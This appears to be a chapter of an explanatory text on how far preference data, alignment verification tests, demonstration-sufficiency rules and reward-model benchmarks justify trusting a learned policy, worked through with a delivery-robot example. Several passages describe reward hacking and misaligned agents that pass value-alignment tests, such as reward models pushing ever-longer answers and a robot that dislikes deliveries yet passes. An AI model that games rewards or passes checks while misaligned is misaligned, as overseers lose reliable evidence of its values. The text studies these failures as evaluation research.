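Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward can fit all the data from one environment and still be wrong in another. Tests in an empty corridor are therefore weak evidence of how a robot will behave in a crowded one. The designer can draw test runs from the places and times the robot will work, or release it in stages, but has to test again when those conditions change.

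### Better, good enough and safe from disaster

The user might want to trust that a policy is better than another, that its return exceeds some threshold, or that it will not fail badly. Preference data supports the first claim most easily.

With noise-free labels, the ranking of A, B and C guarantees that Q's return is at least 1 higher than C's, whatever the user's exact weights. The ranking constrains Q's own return much less: it has a 5% bound of 0.24 and is zero for a user who cares only about collisions. Whatever two policies have in common cancels when we compare them, even features that the model lacks. Neither Q nor C blocks a doorway, so Q remains better however much the user dislikes blocked doorways. Nothing cancels when we compare one policy with a threshold, so every feature that matters affects whether the policy reaches it.

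A comparison that only counts wins can mislead. Suppose a policy scores 1 on 99% of runs and −1,000 on the other 1%. It wins 99% of comparisons against a policy that always scores 0, but its average return is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01.

The three claims need very different amounts of evidence. If a policy fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

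p ≈ 3/n,

which is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. The table applies this limit to a policy that gains 1 when it succeeds and loses 1,000 when it fails.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| It wins more than half of its comparisons with a policy that scores 0 | 5 wins in a row |
| Its average return is above 0 | about 3,000 runs without a failure |
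| It fails less than once in 10,000 runs | about 30,000 runs without a failure |

The policy that fails on 1% of runs would pass the first test 95% of the time. Even 100 runs would show no failure 37% of the time.

Labels also hide the size of a failure. With β = 1, a labeller comparing a run that loses 10 with a run that scores 0 prefers the worse run about once in 22,000 comparisons. If the worse run loses 1,000 instead, the labeller practically never prefers it. A few hundred labels would therefore look the same in both cases.

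Comparing batches of runs helps with both problems. About 63% of batches of 100 runs contain at least one failure, and one failure outweighs the gains from 99 successful runs, so the policy loses most batch comparisons. The weakness is in comparing single runs, not in preferences as such. However, this only works if labellers notice the failure and know how bad it is.

The limit of 3/n also depends on several conditions:

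- The runs must be independent. If failures depend only on the building, 30,000 runs in 30 buildings amount to 30 trials, and the limit is about 10%.
- Someone must notice each failure. If observers miss half of them, the limit doubles. If they can't see collisions at all, a clean record says nothing about collisions.
- The policy must stay the same, so retraining restarts the count.
- There must be no failures. A single one raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and the designer then needs about 47,000 runs to support a rate below 1 in 10,000.

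### A driving test for values

The user could question the robot directly instead of relying on the score from training. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest set of questions that separates robots with the right values from robots with the wrong ones, and compare it to a driving test. They call a policy ε-aligned if its expected return from every state, under the tester's reward, is within ε of the best achievable. Exact alignment means ε is zero.

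If the tester knows their own reward weights, they can build the test in four steps.

1. Find the best policy under the tester's reward.
2. In each state, pair every best action a with every worse action b, and calculate the feature counts Φ(a) and Φ(b) that result from taking each action and following the best policy afterwards.
3. For each pair, require the robot's weights w′ to satisfy w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0.
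4. Use linear programming to remove every requirement that the others already imply.

A robot that satisfies the remaining requirements is exactly aligned if it is rational, meaning that it always acts optimally for some reward function, and if that function is linear in features the robot shares with the tester. The requirements are inequalities on the robot's reward weights, and they must be strict to exclude a robot whose weights are all zero. The tester can check them by reading the weights directly or by asking the robot to compare trajectories, since each comparison shows whether an inequality holds.

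Two questions are enough to test the delivery robot, namely whether it prefers Q to P and whether it prefers Q to A. Any linear reward that answers yes to both also ranks Q above B and C. However, a robot with the weights (−0.77, −0.64) passes this test although it dislikes deliveries. It prefers Q among the five outcomes because the others involve too many collisions, and P also involves too many deliveries. If it could stay parked for a return of zero, it would do that instead. Passing therefore establishes alignment only in the environment for which the tester designed the questions.

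Brown, Schneider and colleagues prove that two specially built environments can extend the result to every environment with the same states and reward. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's entire optimal policy in both. The assumption of shared features also still matters in practice, because a robot with no feature for blocked doorways would answer both delivery questions correctly, then choose H as soon as it became available.

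Many robots can't report their weights or compare trajectories, so the tester can only check which actions they would take in particular states. A robot that acts partly at random may choose the right action during the test and a different one later, so no such test can rule out false passes. In simulated grid worlds, one method of choosing the states was almost perfectly accurate but occasionally passed a misaligned robot.

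People usually can't write down their own reward weights either. When they can't, the method builds the test from their comparisons of trajectories. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one used only six of the 100 questions the person had answered. In a pilot study with the researchers' own preferences, accuracy was at most 72% on a set of rewards chosen so that about half were aligned. The researchers counted a reward as aligned if its best trajectory looked reasonable. They acknowledge that this criterion is unjustified because it ignores states that a reasonable policy seldom reaches.

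Comparisons between poor runs make a particularly bad test. Suppose the user asks the robot only whether it ranks C above B and B above A. This test is too lenient, because 30% of the reward directions that pass make P the best outcome. It is also too strict, because it rejects 47% of the directions that make Q the best. Brown, Schneider and colleagues also warn that such tests can be too strict, because an aligned robot needs to choose the best option but doesn't have to rank the bad ones correctly.

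### Deciding when the demonstrations are sufficient

A robot can also assess itself. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Trinh, Chen and Brown have the robot request demonstrations until it can bound its own policy loss tightly enough. They measure the loss as a share of the gap between the best policy and a random one:

normalized regret = [J(best) − J(π)] / [J(best) − J(random)].

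A normalized regret of 0 means the policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than random. A user can therefore set a target such as 0.3 without knowing the scale of the reward. After each demonstration, the robot computes a 0.95 Value-at-Risk bound on its normalized regret, much as Brown and Niekum did for policy loss, and stops when the bound is below the target.

If the random policy picks evenly among the five outcomes, applying the same rule to the noise-free ranking of A, B and C gives a bound of 0.74 for Q, so the robot would ask for more data. If the operator also ranks C above a run with three deliveries and four collisions, that ranking rules out P, the bound falls to zero, and the robot can stop asking.

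The rule can also fail badly. The learner that wrongly classified thirty of the operator's runs as competent driving estimated the loss of run A, the operator's worst, as zero. Under the rule, it would therefore stop requesting help and accept that run.

Trinh and colleagues tested the rule mainly with optimal demonstrations. In two simulated tasks with discrete states, the robot almost always stopped at the right time. The rule also needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a method that held some back to check the policy. When the researchers mixed in suboptimal demonstrations, the robot stopped too early in fewer than 5% of cases until these made up about 20% of the set, which is far below the share in a uniformly poor set.

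Eleven people also taught the robot in two of the tasks. In the grid task, the rule needed demonstrations in 22% of the states, while the two simpler stopping rules needed 45% and 64%. Participants rated the rule's policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 14% of the demonstrations in the grid task and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal, so the study doesn't test poor demonstrators either.

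A second version of the rule stops when the robot is confident that it has improved on a baseline policy by a chosen percentage. This comparison should suit poor demonstrators, but the formula divides the improvement by the baseline's return, which may be negative when the baseline is poor. For example, replacing A with Q raises the return from −1.0 to 2.4, but the formula gives (2.4 + 1.0)/(−1.0), or −340%. Using the difference in returns instead would avoid this problem.

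### What reward-model benchmarks predict

The usual evidence for trusting a language model's reward model is its benchmark score, which measures how often it rates the answer known to be best above the others. Three studies tested whether these scores predict the quality of answers produced using the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark on which the reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) measured how much policies improved when trained with different reward models.

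| Study | Reward models | Use | Relation between accuracy and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | picking the best of 16 answers | correlation of 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | reinforcement learning | separates weak from adequate models, then flat |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | reinforcement learning | correlation of −0.28 on the policy's own answers |
| Shang and colleagues | 13, each with four language models | reinforcement learning | correlations below 0.4, some negative |

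Picking the best of 16 answers closely resembles the benchmark, because the reward model ranks answers from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and the table suggests that accuracy then predicts the policy's quality much less well. In Malik and colleagues' training runs, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models did much worse, because they came from a different line of models than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training a good policy. They also report the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, which requires a separate measure of quality.

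Razin and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how far apart a reward model's scores are. A model can rank every answer correctly but give nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, which leaves the policy little to learn from. They prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes it ten times larger. In their experiment, the policy improved more slowly with a perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model than with less accurate models. The negative correlation in the table partly reflects this deliberately constructed case, and they note that other sets of reward models can give different results.

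Some errors even speed up learning, according to Shang and colleagues. Suppose the delivery robot initially produces P more often than Q. Training on the true reward may first make P very common, and the policy then improves only slowly. A learned reward that wrongly gives P a low score would send the robot towards Q sooner. Shang and colleagues therefore stop counting a misranking as an error if the worse answers score below the policy's current average. This usually improved the correlation with the training results, but the correlation stayed weak.

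These findings are less damaging to trust than they may seem, because a reward model that improves the policy slowly leaves it close to where it started, which is disappointing but seldom dangerous. Trust depends more on whether a reward model can score well on a benchmark and still make the policy worse.

Two reward models can score almost equally on a preference benchmark and still produce very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. On *RewardBench 2*, Qwen3-14B scored 87.9 and RRM-32B scored 88.5. When each was used to train the same language model, the reward rose steadily in both cases, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on a range of tasks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

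Lai and colleagues suggest that RRM-32B reached the right verdict for the wrong reason more often than Qwen3-14B did. On *RewardBench 2*, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. In one of their examples, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer, but only because the answer contains a bulleted list. A policy trained on such judgements can learn to write lists. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison involves only two models, which differ in other ways. Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them, though the researchers checked its judgements against people's.

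*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that benchmark scores generally tracked the quality of reward models, but that a higher score didn't always produce a better policy and vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. A reward model with 7 billion parameters encouraged longer and longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), however, which tests whether reward models follow individual users' criteria, claims that its scores correlate significantly better than those of other benchmarks with the results of both answer selection and reinforcement learning.

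### What people add to automated judges

Much of this evidence comes from comparing models with other models. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. If ArmoRM scores an answer highly for a bad reason, their measurements count it as a success. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) relied more on people, combining a large set of human preferences with results from training. It found that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

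New human comparisons can reveal errors that automated judges share. Suppose an automated judge prefers the new policy in 70% of 10,000 pairs. The margin of error is only 0.9 percentage points, but that accounts only for chance variation, not bias. People then label a random 400 of these pairs and disagree with the judge on 60. The judge chose the new policy in 50 of those and the old one in 10. It therefore overstated the new policy's win rate by about 10 points, and the corrected estimate is 60%, with a margin of 3.8 points.

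The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of error of 4.8 points, so the 10,000 automated judgements improve the precision a little. The human labels remove most of the judge's large bias, but they can't remove a bias that the labellers share with the judge, such as favouring long answers.

### How far the trust can go

A user who relies on preferences can point out that deployment is usually a choice between two policies. For the delivery robot, the alternative to Q is the operator's own driving, which nobody has tested over 30,000 runs either. The ranking of the operator's poor runs already shows that Q is better by a clear margin. The designer can then collect new comparisons from the real corridors, made by labellers who see the collisions and took no part in training. This justifies trusting only this policy, in these corridors, until the next check. If the worst likely failure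 is a damaged parcel, the user can accept discovering the remaining errors through use.

A sceptic can reply that more preferences can't fill the most dangerous gaps. Labellers may all overlook the same harm, the model may lack a relevant feature, or a disaster may be too rare to appear in the tests. In each case, the labels can be as consistent and the intervals as narrow as they would be for a safe policy. New labels can correct such an error only after the harm has happened and someone has noticed it, which may be too late if one failure cancels the benefit of 1,000 successes.

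The sceptic is right that preference data can't justify the claim that a policy will not fail badly, but the data can still support the claim that one policy is better than another. How far preferences can be trusted depends mainly on the largest possible loss, and other kinds of evidence can establish a limit on that loss. For the policy that fails on 1% of runs, suppose engineers add a speed limit and an automatic stop that reduce the loss from a failure from 1,000 to 10. The average return rises from −9.01 to 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, although the policy fails just as often. Winning 99% of comparisons is then a reasonable basis for choosing it. The engineers still need to test the brakes and sensors to show that the automatic stop works.
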